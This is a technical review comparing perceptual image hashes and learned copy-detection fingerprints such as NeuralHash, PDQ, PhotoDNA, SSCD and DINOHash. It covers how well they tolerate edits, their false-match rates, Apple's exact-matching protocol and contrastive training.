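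They call NeuralHash the most robust of the three. That holds for rotation, which changed 31 per cent of its hashes by more than 40 per cent, compared with at least 98 per cent of the hashes from each of the other two. With the vignette filter, though, fewer PDQ hashes than NeuralHash hashes changed by more than 30 per cent. They also write that the newer NeuralHash is still weak against mirroring, but they mirrored no pictures themselves and based this on McKeown and Buchanan's test of the older version.

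The resizing row conflicts with the other main study of PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues found that resizing changed more than 10 per cent of the PhotoDNA bits for nearly every picture, while Steinebach, in 2024, found that resizing caused no difficulty. Some of the conflict probably comes from how the two studies measured distance. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits are 144 numbers of 8 bits each, and Madden and colleagues counted differing bits. If one of the numbers rises from 127 (01111111 in binary) to 128 (10000000), all eight of its bits flip, although the number has hardly changed. Steinebach measured the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, so the same change counts as 1.

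This can't be the whole explanation, because compression also changes the numbers slightly, and it had almost no effect in Madden and colleagues' test. They may have shrunk some pictures much further than Steinebach, whose resized copies ranged from a little under half the original's size to a quarter larger.

Steinebach applied his edits to two sets of pictures. One was 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which make false matches more likely. The other was 40,000 pictures from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs.

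PhotoDNA tolerated JPEG compression very well. On the COCO pictures, saving at quality 30 gave almost the same distances as saving at quality 80, and only 8 per cent of the copies were more than 100 units from the original. But trimming nine rows and nine columns of pixels from one corner, about 1.4 per cent of the longer side in most of these pictures, put 74 per cent of the copies beyond 100. Most would still have matched at the threshold of 150 to 175 that Steinebach considers a good compromise. Somewhat larger crops still removed only a small part of the picture, but they defeated the hash unless he raised the threshold so far that false matches became unavoidable.

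This fits PhotoDNA's design, which shrinks each image to 26 × 26 grey pixels. In a photograph 400 pixels wide, each grey pixel spans about 15 original pixels, so a crop of one or two pixels leaves almost everything in the same grey pixel as before. Once the crop approaches the width of a grey pixel, edges near the trimmed sides start moving into neighbouring grey pixels, and the sums for those squares change.

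These results also cast doubt on a claim by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of abuse material, that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2 per cent of copies. Steinebach, who cites the claim, considers such a rate unrealistic if the copies include cropped ones.

Steinebach did not include rotated or mirrored pictures in this test, but he concluded from the structure of the hash that it has no built-in way to handle them. He also mentions a June 2023 note in which Microsoft announced a PhotoDNA update that handles both. The poor rotation figures above may therefore not apply to a service that has installed the update.

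### Newer measurements

McKeown's 2025 study uses another random set of 250,000 Flickr pictures. It measures how well hash distances separate edited copies from unrelated pictures, which is more practical than counting how many bits changed. The score, called the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen edited copy is closer to its original than a randomly chosen unrelated picture is. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

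| Edit | NeuralHash | PDQ | pHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 0.988 | 0.502 | 0.675 |
| Mirrored left to right | 0.930 | 0.515 | 0.496 |
| A quarter cropped from the left and from the top | 0.996 | 0.527 | 0.586 |
| White border drawn over the edges | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Another picture pasted over the top-left part | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.944 |

By this measure, NeuralHash is far ahead of the older hashes on rotation and cropping. Many of its bits change when a picture is rotated by 15 degrees, but the copy's hash is nearly always still closer to the original's than an unrelated picture's would be. The score somewhat overstates how well NeuralHash would work in practice, because it compares each copy with only one unrelated picture, while a registry may hold millions, any of which could happen to be close. PDQ's score for rotation is no better than chance, which is consistent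 with *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, where PDQ found none of the originals after the same rotation.

The order reverses in the last row of the table, which covers pasting a second picture over part of the first and leaving the rest in place. PDQ handled this edit perfectly, while NeuralHash did worse on it than on any other edit in the table. NeuralHash's advantage when content moves within the frame evidently doesn't extend to every kind of edit.

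These studies agree on the broad pattern. Moderate compression changes all the hashes only slightly, and so does ordinary resizing, although its effect on PhotoDNA is disputed. Rotation and mirroring change most of the hashes severely, while crops and added borders change the hand-designed hashes much more than NeuralHash. Changes of tone range from harmless to as bad as mirroring, depending on their strength. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also report in 2026 that NeuralHash often gives different hashes to pictures that people would call the same, and Apple reproduced their results.

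Exact comparisons between the studies are much less reliable. *PHASER* (2024), which presents open-source software for testing perceptual hashes, notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. The versions of NeuralHash tested also differ, and Apple's planned scanner might have behaved differently from all of them. Edits with the same name are often different too. McKeown and Buchanan's 2022 border was added around the picture and made the file larger, whereas McKeown's 2025 border covered the picture's edges. Almost 40 per cent of PDQ's bits changed with the first border, but PDQ separated copies from other pictures perfectly with the second.

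The researchers mostly tested one edit at a time, but real copies often go through several. A screenshot of a photograph on a phone may be cropped, framed, resized and compressed before anyone uploads it. Struppek and colleagues assume that combined edits change the hash even more, and often they probably do. But one edit can also reverse the effect of another. PDQ does badly when a picture is only cropped or only framed, because both move the content. Cropping a picture and then adding a border exactly as wide as the strip removed gives the same result as drawing a border over its edges. The remaining content returns to its original place, and PDQ can match the picture again. Adding up the effects of single edits therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of several together.

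## When does a changed fingerprint become a missed match?

Trimming 5 per cent from each side of a photograph changes about 6 of its 96 NeuralHash bits on average. A system that requires identical hashes will miss about 99 in 100 of the cropped copies, but one that accepts up to 19 differing bits should find nearly all of them.

A claim about whether a hash tolerates an edit needs to specify the matching rule. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported early tests in which NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Yet in McKeown and Buchanan's test, about half of the heavily compressed copies had at least one changed bit, so a rule requiring identical hashes would have missed those too.

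### Exact matching

Apple's planned scanner requires hashes to match exactly because of its cryptography. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol that lets Apple learn which of a user's photos have hashes in the registry, without learning anything about the content of the others.

Apple's server uses a cryptographic function to turn each registry hash into a point on an elliptic curve. It multiplies the point by a secret number and stores the result in a table, at one of two positions that depend on the hash. When a user uploads a photograph, the phone computes its NeuralHash, looks up the two positions where that hash could be, and uses the entries there to encrypt a small package of data. The server can decrypt the package only if one of the entries came from exactly the same hash. Changing one bit of the NeuralHash leads to an unrelated point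 on the curve, so the server can't decrypt the package.

Apple's protocol has no step that could take near-collisions (almost identical hashes) into account, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Apple's published documents also do so. Bhowmick and colleagues call one version "fuzzy", but the word refers to decoy matches that the phone adds to stop Apple from counting the real ones until an account has enough of them.

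Storing variants of each hash in the registry can make up for only a few flipped bits. Covering every hash with up to one changed bit takes 97 entries per picture, and covering up to two changed bits takes 4,657. Covering up to five takes about 65 million, and a 5 per cent crop changes more than five bits on average.

The protocol also misses a few identical hashes by design, because the server drops registry entries that don't fit into the table. Bhowmick and colleagues expect this to have little impact, since the server drops a different random selection with each registry update.

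In a software blog post in August 2021, Tsai quoted a commenter who doubted that exact matching could work at all, having seen a 9-bit difference between an iPad and a Mac. That is one anecdote, but the commenter also argued that no useful perceptual hash can stay the same under every small change. Suppose somebody turns one photograph into a completely different one through thousands of changes, each too small to see. A useful hash must differ between the first and last photographs, so at least one step must change it, even though the pictures before and after that step look identical.

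A tolerant rule has a boundary like this as well, but it lies further from the original.

### How many copies keep the whole hash?

If every bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that all 96 bits of the hash stay the same is (1 − p)⁹⁶. For p = 0.05, roughly the effect of rotating a picture by one degree, only about 0.7 per cent of copies would keep their hash.

The table compares this formula with what McKeown and Buchanan measured in 2022.

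| Edit | Average share of bits changed | Predicted share of hashes unchanged | Measured share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.8% | 46% | 49% |
| Logo and text in one corner | 5.5% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 96-pixel thumbnail | 8.1% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Mirrored left to right | 28.2% | practically 0% | 0.1% |

More hashes stay unchanged than the formula predicts, because flipped bits are not spread evenly over the pictures. Suppose an edit changes no bits in half of the pictures and 10 per cent of the bits in the other half. On average, 5 per cent of the bits change, but half of the copies keep their hash. More hashes also stay unchanged when bits tend to flip together, because each hash then has fewer independent chances to change.

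The logo and the crop changed about as many bits as a one-degree rotation does, and 1 to 4 per cent of those copies kept their original hash. The figure for the rotation is probably similar. That is higher than the 0.7 per cent from the formula, but a rule that requires an exact match would still miss well over nine in ten rotated copies.

### Accepting some differing bits

Suppose that a rule accepts up to k differing bits. The simplest way to estimate how many false matches this causes is to treat the bits of unrelated hashes as independent fair coins. The chance that an unrelated pair matches is then:

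P(match) = (1 / 2⁹⁶) × the sum of C(96, i) for i from 0 to k

Here C(96, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 96 bits differ. A query gets compared with every entry in the registry, so:

expected false matches per query = registry size × P(match)

The second formula holds even if the registry entries resemble one another, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. The first formula does need the coins to be fair and independent. Together they give these figures for a registry of one million pictures:

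| Differing bits allowed | Chance that an unrelated pair matches | Expected false matches per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 19 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 |
| 28 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 27 |
| 36 | 0.009 | about 9,200 |

Under this model, allowing 10 differing bits would accept the average slightly cropped copy as a match, and false matches would remain extremely rare.

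Mirrored copies differ from their originals by 27 or 28 bits on average. A threshold of 28 bits would miss nearly half of them, because the number of changed bits varies so much between pictures, and it would produce 27 false matches for every query. Catching five in six mirrored copies would take a threshold of about 39 bits, at which about 40,000 unrelated pictures would also match.

A longer hash can allow more bits to differ before false matches become likely. If each bit were an independent, fair coin flip, PDQ's recommended threshold of 30 differing bits out of 256 would produce a false match in about one pair in 10³⁸. Allowing about the same share of NeuralHash's bits to differ, 11 out of 96, would produce one in about 10¹⁵.

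But Apple's own test shows that real hashes don't behave like fair coins. For a registry of one million, the coin-flip model predicts about 10⁻¹⁵ false matches among 100 million photographs at a threshold of zero, but Apple found three. No realistic registry size could explain the difference.

*neuralhash collisions* (2021), from the computer-vision company Roboflow, reports two more such cases in ImageNet, each a pair of different, unedited pictures with identical NeuralHashes. If the search covered the usual 1.28 million training pictures, about one in every 400 billion possible pairs matched.

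### Requiring several matches before acting

Apple assumed that one ordinary photograph in a million would match falsely, over 30 times the rate it had measured, rather than relying on the fair-coin model. It then chose how many matches an account needed before anyone could review it, aiming to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of 5 million photographs would produce 5 false matches on average, and the chance of reaching the planned threshold of 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

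That last step assumes that false matches within one account are independent, which is doubtful. Tsai (2021) quotes the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, who pointed out that a burst of photographs contains different pictures of the same subject. If one happens to match a registry entry, the others are much more likely to match it too.

Apple also pointed to a second, secret hash on its servers, which would recheck flagged pictures before a person looked at them. That check can remove false matches, but it can't recover a copy that the first hash missed. Missed copies can also keep an account below the threshold for review. An account with 40 known pictures would escape review if just over a quarter of them failed to match.

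### Testing the hashes on faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran the most thorough test of the independence assumption. They took NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and hashed all 202,599 photographs in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. They also hashed pictures without people and copies of the portraits blurred to varying degrees.

When two pictures in a set had the same hash, the researchers checked whether a person would call them the same, and they counted doubtful cases as correct matches. They had also found at least 4,629 duplicates or very similar pictures in CelebA that should share a hash with another picture, which let them estimate how many matches NeuralHash missed.

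| Portraits | False collisions | Hashes computed before the first one | Similar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blurred | 12 | about 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Lightly blurred | 12 | about 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | about 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Moderately blurred | 126 | about 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Heavily blurred | 270 | about 3,100 | 47.3% |

The pictures without people produced no false collisions. The reported shares of missed matches seem slightly too low, since the study's formula and counts give 66.3 per cent for the portraits without blur, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusions.

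Blurring the whole picture more heavily increased false collisions and reduced missed matches, presumably because it removed details that distinguish one portrait from another. The researchers compared blurred pictures only with others in the same blurred set, so their figures don't show how often a blurred copy would fail to match its sharp original.

Faces collide so early partly because they make many of the bits lopsided. A bit that is 1 with probability p agrees in two unrelated pictures with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 for a fair bit, but 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80 per cent of pictures. Multiplying these probabilities over all 96 bits gives the chance that two hashes are identical. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that this lopsidedness alone would bring the first expected collision among faces forward from about 2⁴⁸ hashes to 2⁴³·⁵.

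The actual first collision came at about 2¹⁶, so most of the gap must come from bits that depend on each other. Two independent fair bits should agree about half the time. Among pictures without people, 0.2 per cent of bit pairs agreed less than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent among unblurred faces and 48 per cent among heavily blurred ones. The study estimates that for unblurred faces, NeuralHash collides as often as an ideal hash of only about 31 bits.

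The registry formula requires a collision rate per pair. The unblurred portraits form nearly 20 billion pairs of different pictures, and 12 of these pairs collided, or about one in 1.6 billion. If the hash bits were independent fair coin flips, a similar rate would occur only at a tolerance of 19 bits. With a registry of one million such portraits, a rule that requires exact matches would produce about one false match per 1,600 uploaded portraits.

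This is much worse than the rate Apple measured, as expected for a collection of mostly frontal portraits. Apple's test is better evidence of the rate for the average upload to its planned system, but the face test is more useful for judging how much the rate depends on what the pictures show.

The 4,629 similar pictures included identical images and copies with a different filter, but also separate photographs of the same person in a very close pose. A fingerprint meant to detect copies need not match two separate photographs. The 65 per cent figure is therefore not the share of edited copies that NeuralHash misses, and the share for simple duplicates is probably lower. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted only identical hashes as matches. They expect that accepting near matches would reduce the misses but produce many more false matches.

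### PhotoDNA's near-collisions

PhotoDNA's matching rule is tolerant, so its results show this trade-off. Microsoft doesn't publish PhotoDNA's threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the unblurred portraits with thresholds of 150 and 175, the straight-line distances that Steinebach had recommended.

| Threshold | False near-collisions | Hashes computed before the first one | Similar pictures missed |
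|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | about 130,000 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 17.8% |

PhotoDNA missed far fewer of the similar pictures than NeuralHash did with exact matching. The closest false pair was at a distance of 144, whereas Steinebach's earlier analysis found none below 200. The difference may simply reflect how alike the portraits are, but it means a threshold that looks safe on one collection may not be safe on another.

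The European Commission says PhotoDNA's rate of false matches is no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to testimony that Farid gave in 2019 without explaining how it was derived. They conclude that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher. But their rate is the share of pictures that collide with at least one other picture in the set, so it rises as the set grows. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175, they estimate 0.16 per cent for a million faces and 16.1 per cent for 100 million.

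Counting false matches per pair of images, the gap between PhotoDNA's measured rate and the official figure of one in 50 billion depends heavily on the threshold. At one threshold, there was one false match among nearly 20 billion pairs, which is within a factor of three of the official figure, although a single case can't establish a rate. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about one in 600 million, roughly 80 times the official figure. But counting per pair is the interpretation most favorable to PhotoDNA. Microsoft, Farid and the American child-protection clearinghouse originally set the figure in 2008 as a limit on how many images the technology may misclassify, and it compares each image with a whole registry. By that standard, PhotoDNA would fail by a wide margin on faces at either threshold.

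Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple acknowledged the problems they found and said it was investigating solutions. They describe their talks with Microsoft as constructive and confirm that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use. They also tested a newer version of NeuralHash that appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. It produced 12 false collisions on unblurred faces, the same number as the older version, but more than the older version on every blurred set.

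It is still unclear whether the error rates carry over to abuse material. The researchers asked organisations that hold such material to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time the study was submitted.

### Why one study found no missed copies at all

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualShield, a protection for learned hashes. It reports that, in comparison tests without DualShield, 0.0 per cent of ordinarily edited copies escaped NeuralHash. This seems to contradict the large bit changes that earlier studies measured.

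Details in the appendix explain most of the difference. Sun and colleagues count two hashes as a match if they differ in at most 20 per cent of their bits, or 19 of NeuralHash's 96. They tried each of seven edits at several strengths, but the reported figure covers only the mildest. The mildest rotation they list is 2 degrees, and the mildest crop keeps 90 per cent of each side. They did not test mirror flips.

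| Study | Edit | What the study counted | Result for NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Rotation by 1 degree | Average share of bits changed | Just over 5% |
| McKeown and Buchanan | 5% cropped from each side | Average share of bits changed | 6.1% |
| McKeown and Buchanan | 5% cropped from each side | Copies with any bit changed | 98.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Rotation by 2 degrees, or crop to 90% of each side | Copies with more than 20% of bits changed | 0.0% |
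| Madden and colleagues | Rotation by a random angle | Copies with more than 30% of bits changed | 96% |

If the crops were central, keeping 90 per cent of each side is the same edit as trimming 5 per cent from each edge. The average change of about 6 bits is far below the 19 that Sun and colleagues allow. A 2-degree rotation should also change about 6 bits. The studies' findings about the hash are consistent, but their results look so different because one requires every bit to match, while the other allows up to 19 to change.

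Stronger edits would have produced misses under the same rule. Based on McKeown and Buchanan's figures, only about a quarter of mirrored copies would stay within 19 bits. Rotating an image by 32 degrees changes 29 or more bits on average.

The sample was also small, with 50 pictures from each of three collections. Even if all 150 copies still match after a given edit, the true share of missed matches could be as high as about 2 per cent.

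A missed-match rate is also hard to interpret without the false-match rate. In the same test, C-PDQ, a hash trained for provable robustness, missed 0.0 per cent of edited copies. It did so only because the threshold was so loose that it also matched 100 per cent of unrelated pairs.

NeuralHash produced no false matches among the 2,000 unrelated pairs in this check. That rules out a collapse like C-PDQ's, but 2,000 pairs are too few to show that a threshold of 19 bits would work for a large registry. If one in 10,000 unrelated pairs matched falsely, a sample of 2,000 would usually contain no false matches, but each query against a registry of one million would produce about 100.

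## Do fingerprints trained on edited copies hold up better?

A matching threshold works well only if edited copies end up much closer to their originals than unrelated pictures do. Engineers can train a network for this directly by showing it pictures alongside edited copies, and such networks hold up better than hand-designed hashes. In an October 2026 comparison covering 35 kinds of edit, the best network detected about 76 per cent of edited copies and PDQ about half. But the size of the lead depends heavily on what else is in the registry, and pasting a picture into a larger one still causes serious problems for all of them.

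### One step of contrastive training

The usual method is contrastive training. Like NeuralHash's training, it pulls the embeddings of a picture's edited copies together and pushes those of other pictures away. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) at Meta used it to build SSCD, a copy-detection descriptor, which is an embedding trained specifically to recognise edited copies of the same picture.

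In each training step, the program draws 4,096 pictures and makes two randomly edited versions of each, 8,192 in total. The network turns every version into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the program scales to a length of 1. The program compares all the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Each version has one match, made from the same picture, and the other 8,190 versions come from different pictures. The loss measures how poorly the network distinguished matches from non-matches, and the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this with new batches until it has gone through the whole collection 100 times.

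For a version i with partner j, the loss is:

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / the sum over all k ≠ i of exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the temperature τ is a fixed number, 0.05 for SSCD. The fraction is the partner's share of a total that includes every other version in the batch. If the partner is far more similar than any version of a different image, its share is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero.

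Suppose a rotated photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to its partner, and only one unrelated image is similar enough to matter. If the unrelated image's similarity is 0.5, the partner's share is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it is 0.7, the partner's share falls to 12 per cent and the loss rises to 2.13, so training changes the network much more. A lower temperature makes small differences in similarity count for more. At a temperature of 0.1, the partner's shares in the two cases would be 73 and 27 per cent instead of 88 and 12.

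The loss also has to penalize similarity between unrelated pictures. If it rewarded only similarity between edited copies of the same picture, the network could get a perfect score by giving every picture the same embedding.

### What SSCD adds

Contrastive training on edited copies is not enough by itself to make a good copy detector. SimCLR, the general-purpose method that SSCD builds on, trains on crops, mirror flips, colour changes and blur, yet it detects copies poorly.

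Pizzi and colleagues measured this on data from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a copy detection contest. The data include a registry of one million pictures and 50,000 queries, of which only 10,000 are copies of something in the registry. Their score, micro average precision, ranks the proposed matches for all queries in one list, most confident first, and checks how many are correct at each point down the list. A system scores 100 if it finds every copy and ranks all the true matches above all the false ones. The score is demanding because similarities must be comparable between queries, as they must be when the same threshold is used for every query.

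The table shows how the score rose as they changed SimCLR into SSCD one step at a time.

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| SimCLR with an embedding of 128 numbers | 9.4 |
| A different way of averaging the network's last layer | 11.1 |
| Stronger blur in the training edits | 14.1 |
| Lower temperature | 26.0 |
| 512 numbers instead of 128 | 27.5 |
| Simpler final layer | 33.0 |
| Entropy term in the loss | 50.4 |
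| Rotation, text, emoji and compression in the training edits | 55.5 |
| Mixtures of two pictures | 56.8 |

Every row uses the same type of network and the same ImageNet training pictures, so the gains come from the method. The three changes to the training edits added 9.4 points in total, while the entropy term added 17.4. The steps interact, so the split might differ if they were added in another order, and the starting point had already trained on some edits. Still, a longer list of training edits was only part of what made SSCD better.

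The new edits were also fairly rare. Each training picture had a 10 per cent chance of being rotated, with half the rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and half by any angle. It had a 10 per cent chance of added text, a 20 per cent chance of an added emoji and a 20 per cent chance of JPEG compression. About one picture in 20 was either blended with another or had a rectangle from another pasted in.

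The entropy term spreads the embeddings out. For each picture, the program finds the closest embedding from a different picture and adds a penalty of −log(distance) to the loss. The logarithm makes the repulsion strong between near neighbours and much weaker as they separate. SimCLR, trained without the term, used only about 256 of its 512 dimensions, while SSCD, trained with it, used all of them, and its distances were roughly comparable across pictures. Recall@1, the share of copies whose true original ranks first, also rose from 58.6 to 69.8 per cent. That measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so the term did more than make distances comparable.

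The same term made the network worse at classifying pictures. A classifier benefits when all photographs of dogs lie close together, but a copy detector should keep photographs of two different dogs far apart. Too much weight on the term also ruined the copy detector, because the embeddings spread out evenly but copies no longer lay near their originals.

When SimCLR matched the wrong pictures, it often paired blurry pictures with other blurry ones, and pictures containing slanted text with others that had slanted text. Its embeddings apparently recorded the edit as well as the content, even though blur was among its training edits.

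Pizzi and colleagues warn that the challenge partly inspired their training edits, so SSCD might be overfitted to it. Two of their results make this less worrying. The version that scored 50.4 was trained with none of those edits, only a strong blur that they had tuned on other data. On Copydays, an older and smaller collection of edited photographs for which they did no tuning, SSCD scored 98.1, compared with 92.3 for the best general-purpose network.

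### The winner of the 2021 challenge

*Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (2021) describes the system that won the contest's descriptor track, where each picture gets a single embedding. It trains a convolutional network, EfficientNetV2, with a large memory bank, which keeps embeddings from earlier batches so that each picture can be compared with many more unrelated pictures for little extra computation. SSCD's results suggest that comparing against more pictures helps. When Pizzi and colleagues increased the batch from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures, the score rose from 54.4 to 59.4.

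The winner also corrects its embeddings after training. Some pictures, such as plain objects on a white background, resemble many others, which inflates their similarity scores. The system compares each embedding with those of pictures known not to match and subtracts the ones it most resembles, leaving an embedding more specific to the picture. Pizzi and colleagues tried a related correction that lowers a query's scores based on how closely it resembles a background collection. This raised their best standard model's result from 61.5 to 72.5, but they caution that it complicates the system and can make it harder to find copies that look like the background pictures.

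The winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge trained on edits that closely imitated the manipulations in the contest's own data. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), careful tuning of the training edits was one of the main techniques behind the top entries, along with score corrections, a separate step to detect overlays, and comparisons between parts of one picture and the whole of another. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a team anticipated the contest's edits.

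### DINOHash

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* introduced DINOHash in 2025. Like NeuralHash, DINOHash produces 96 bits. It starts from DINOv2-B, a version of the general-purpose DINOv2 transformer whose embedding has 768 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, condenses these into 96 numbers that are uncorrelated over the training pictures. Each bit of the hash records whether one of these 96 numbers is positive or negative.

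DINOHash's developers then fine-tuned the network against optimised edits. They first trained it only to give a picture and its edited version the same hash, and it learned to give every picture the same hash. In the second attempt, they trained it to give the edited version the hash that the original network gave the clean picture. Neither attempt used contrastive training on ordinary edited copies, so DINOHash's tolerance of crops and filters probably comes mostly from DINOv2's own training, which used crops, colour changes and blur.

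The developers compared DINOHash with NeuralHash on one million AI-generated pictures. They imitated a screenshot by cropping 20 per cent from each side and saving the result as a JPEG at quality 30, then changed the brightness or contrast, or applied one of two smoothing filters. In a harder version they also erased a square and added a line of random text. Clearly more of DINOHash's bits stayed the same than NeuralHash's, and DINOHash found more copies at the same estimated rate of false matches. The developers report that DINOHash raised the average share of unchanged bits by 12 per cent over earlier hashes and watermarks.

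This is reasonable evidence that DINOHash handles a crop followed by heavy compression better than NeuralHash. But the test included no rotations or mirror flips, which change NeuralHash's bits the most. The developers had also fine-tuned DINOHash on pictures from the collection they tested it on, an advantage NeuralHash did not have.

The false-match rates are even weaker evidence, because the developers calculated them by assuming that every bit is an independent fair coin flip, rather than measuring how often different pictures matched. Removing correlations brings the hash closer to that assumption, but uncorrelated numbers can still depend on one another, and the correlations may reappear in a new set of pictures.

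### A test with measured false matches

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* measured false matches for 21 image fingerprints on the same pictures. Its registry holds 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. The queries were 2,000 of these photographs and 35 edited copies of each, 72,000 images in all. About a third of the edits are crops or geometric changes such as rotation, flipping and skewing. The rest include compression, rescaling, changes of tone, noise, overlays and two chains of several edits.

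To set the thresholds, the researchers took 769 unregistered photographs, edited them in the same ways, and compared every version with every registry entry, about 2.7 billion pairs in all. They chose each fingerprint's threshold so that roughly one pair in ten million would pass, which is about 270 pairs, or one false match per hundred queries. They then tested the thresholds on 26,820 queries from a separate set of unregistered photographs. DINOv2-S, the small version of DINOv2, produced 180 false matches and PDQ produced 267, so the thresholds worked about as intended.

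An edited copy counts as detected only if its original ranks first and the score passes the threshold. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly ranked copies that passed, calculated as the detection rate divided by Recall@1.

| Fingerprint | Recall@1 | Detected | Correctly ranked copies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | 91.9% | 75.5% | 82% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% | 77% |
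| DINOv2-B | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75% |
| DINOv2-S | 87.7% | 61.2% | 70% |
| DINOv2-S reduced to 256 bits | 83.2% | 51.9% | 62% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% | 85% |
| pHash | 56.3% | 37.3% | 66% |
| OpenCLIP | 86.4% | 35.6% | 41% |
| DINOHash | 76.9% | 23.7% | 31% |

The two fingerprints trained for copy detection scored highest. The winner's lead over the runner-up, SSCD, was small but unlikely to be chance, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 6 points. PDQ reached 54.6 per cent, well below both, even when the system also tried rotated and mirrored versions of the query.

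DINOv2 did nearly as well as SSCD, although its developers built it for general use. It had also trained on some edited copies, so the table doesn't compare networks trained on edits with networks that weren't. The networks also differ in size, design and training pictures. SSCD's step-by-step results are better evidence of what the training contributes.

OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, ranked the right original first for 86 per cent of the copies but detected only 36 per cent. General knowledge about pictures can be a handicap in this task. Two different photographs of white mugs could have the same caption, so training on captions does little to separate them.

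The totals count every edit equally, so they don't estimate how many copies a real service would catch. All of the fingerprints would do better on a service that received mostly recompressed pictures and much worse on one that received mostly screenshots.

### Why DINOHash ranks well but detects little

Recall@1 measures only whether the true original is closer to the query image than every other entry in the registry. Detection also requires the original to be within a fixed distance of the query, and that limit is determined by the most similar unrelated pictures.

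Suppose an edited copy's hash differs from its original's in 20 of 96 bits, and from every other entry's in at least 25. The original ranks first, so the copy counts towards Recall@1. But if a few unrelated pairs elsewhere in the catalogue differ in only 12 bits, the threshold has to be 11 or lower to keep them from matching, so the system misses the copy. These numbers are made up, but something like this happened to more than two thirds of the copies that DINOHash ranked correctly.

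If DINOHash's bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a threshold of 22 differing bits would keep false matches below one pair in ten million. The benchmark results do not include the threshold the hash needed. Its low detection rate suggests a much stricter one, presumably because the hashes of many product photographs are far more alike than random bits would be.

A short hash also offers few possible thresholds, because the limit has to be a whole number of bits, and allowing one more can let in several times as many false matches. The researchers also set thresholds by a second rule, which allowed up to 1 per cent of unregistered queries to match something. In the check on separate photographs, DINOHash matched only 0.2 per cent, presumably because allowing one more bit would have exceeded the 1 per cent limit when they set the threshold. When they repeated the calculations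 with resampled pictures, DINOHash's detection rate under this rule ranged from 23 to 32 per cent, probably because some samples allowed an extra bit.

Keeping more bits improves detection. Reducing DINOv2-S to 256 bits, using the same method of random dividing planes that NeuralHash appears to use, lowered detection from 61.2 to 51.9 per cent. The drop from DINOv2-B to DINOHash was much larger, from 65.0 to 23.7 per cent, though hash length may not explain all of the difference, since fine-tuning may also have reduced accuracy. The embeddings take up much more space, however, with SSCD's 512 numbers needing 2,048 bytes per picture, compared with 32 for PDQ's hash.

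PDQ ranks the right original first for far fewer of the copies than DINOHash does. But when it does, the copy's hash is usually close enough to the original's to pass the threshold as well, unlike with DINOHash.

Other tests have shown a similar gap between overall scores and performance at a threshold. *LCMem* (2025), a study of how to detect when image generators reproduce their training pictures, set thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of new images. At those thresholds, some networks that could tell matching pairs from random ones found at most 7 per cent of the matches. They could not tell a true match from the most similar of many other pictures.

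The benchmark doesn't show how NeuralHash compares with the newer fingerprints, because the researchers didn't test NeuralHash. They also left out PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses solely for child safety. DINOHash did better than NeuralHash in its own developers' test and worse than PDQ at detection in the benchmark. These results don't show that NeuralHash would do worse than PDQ, because the two tests used different pictures and edits, and only the benchmark measured false matches.

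### Large gains on crops, small ones on overlays

The overall averages combine edits that barely affect any fingerprint, such as compression, rescaling and changes of tone, with edits that make most of them fail. Nearly all of the learned fingerprints' advantage comes from edits that move the content. On the crop to 70 per cent of each side, SSCD had a Recall@1 of 98 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for DINOv2-S and zero for PDQ. The 15-degree rotation that defeated PDQ also removed nearly all of the other hand-designed hashes' matches.

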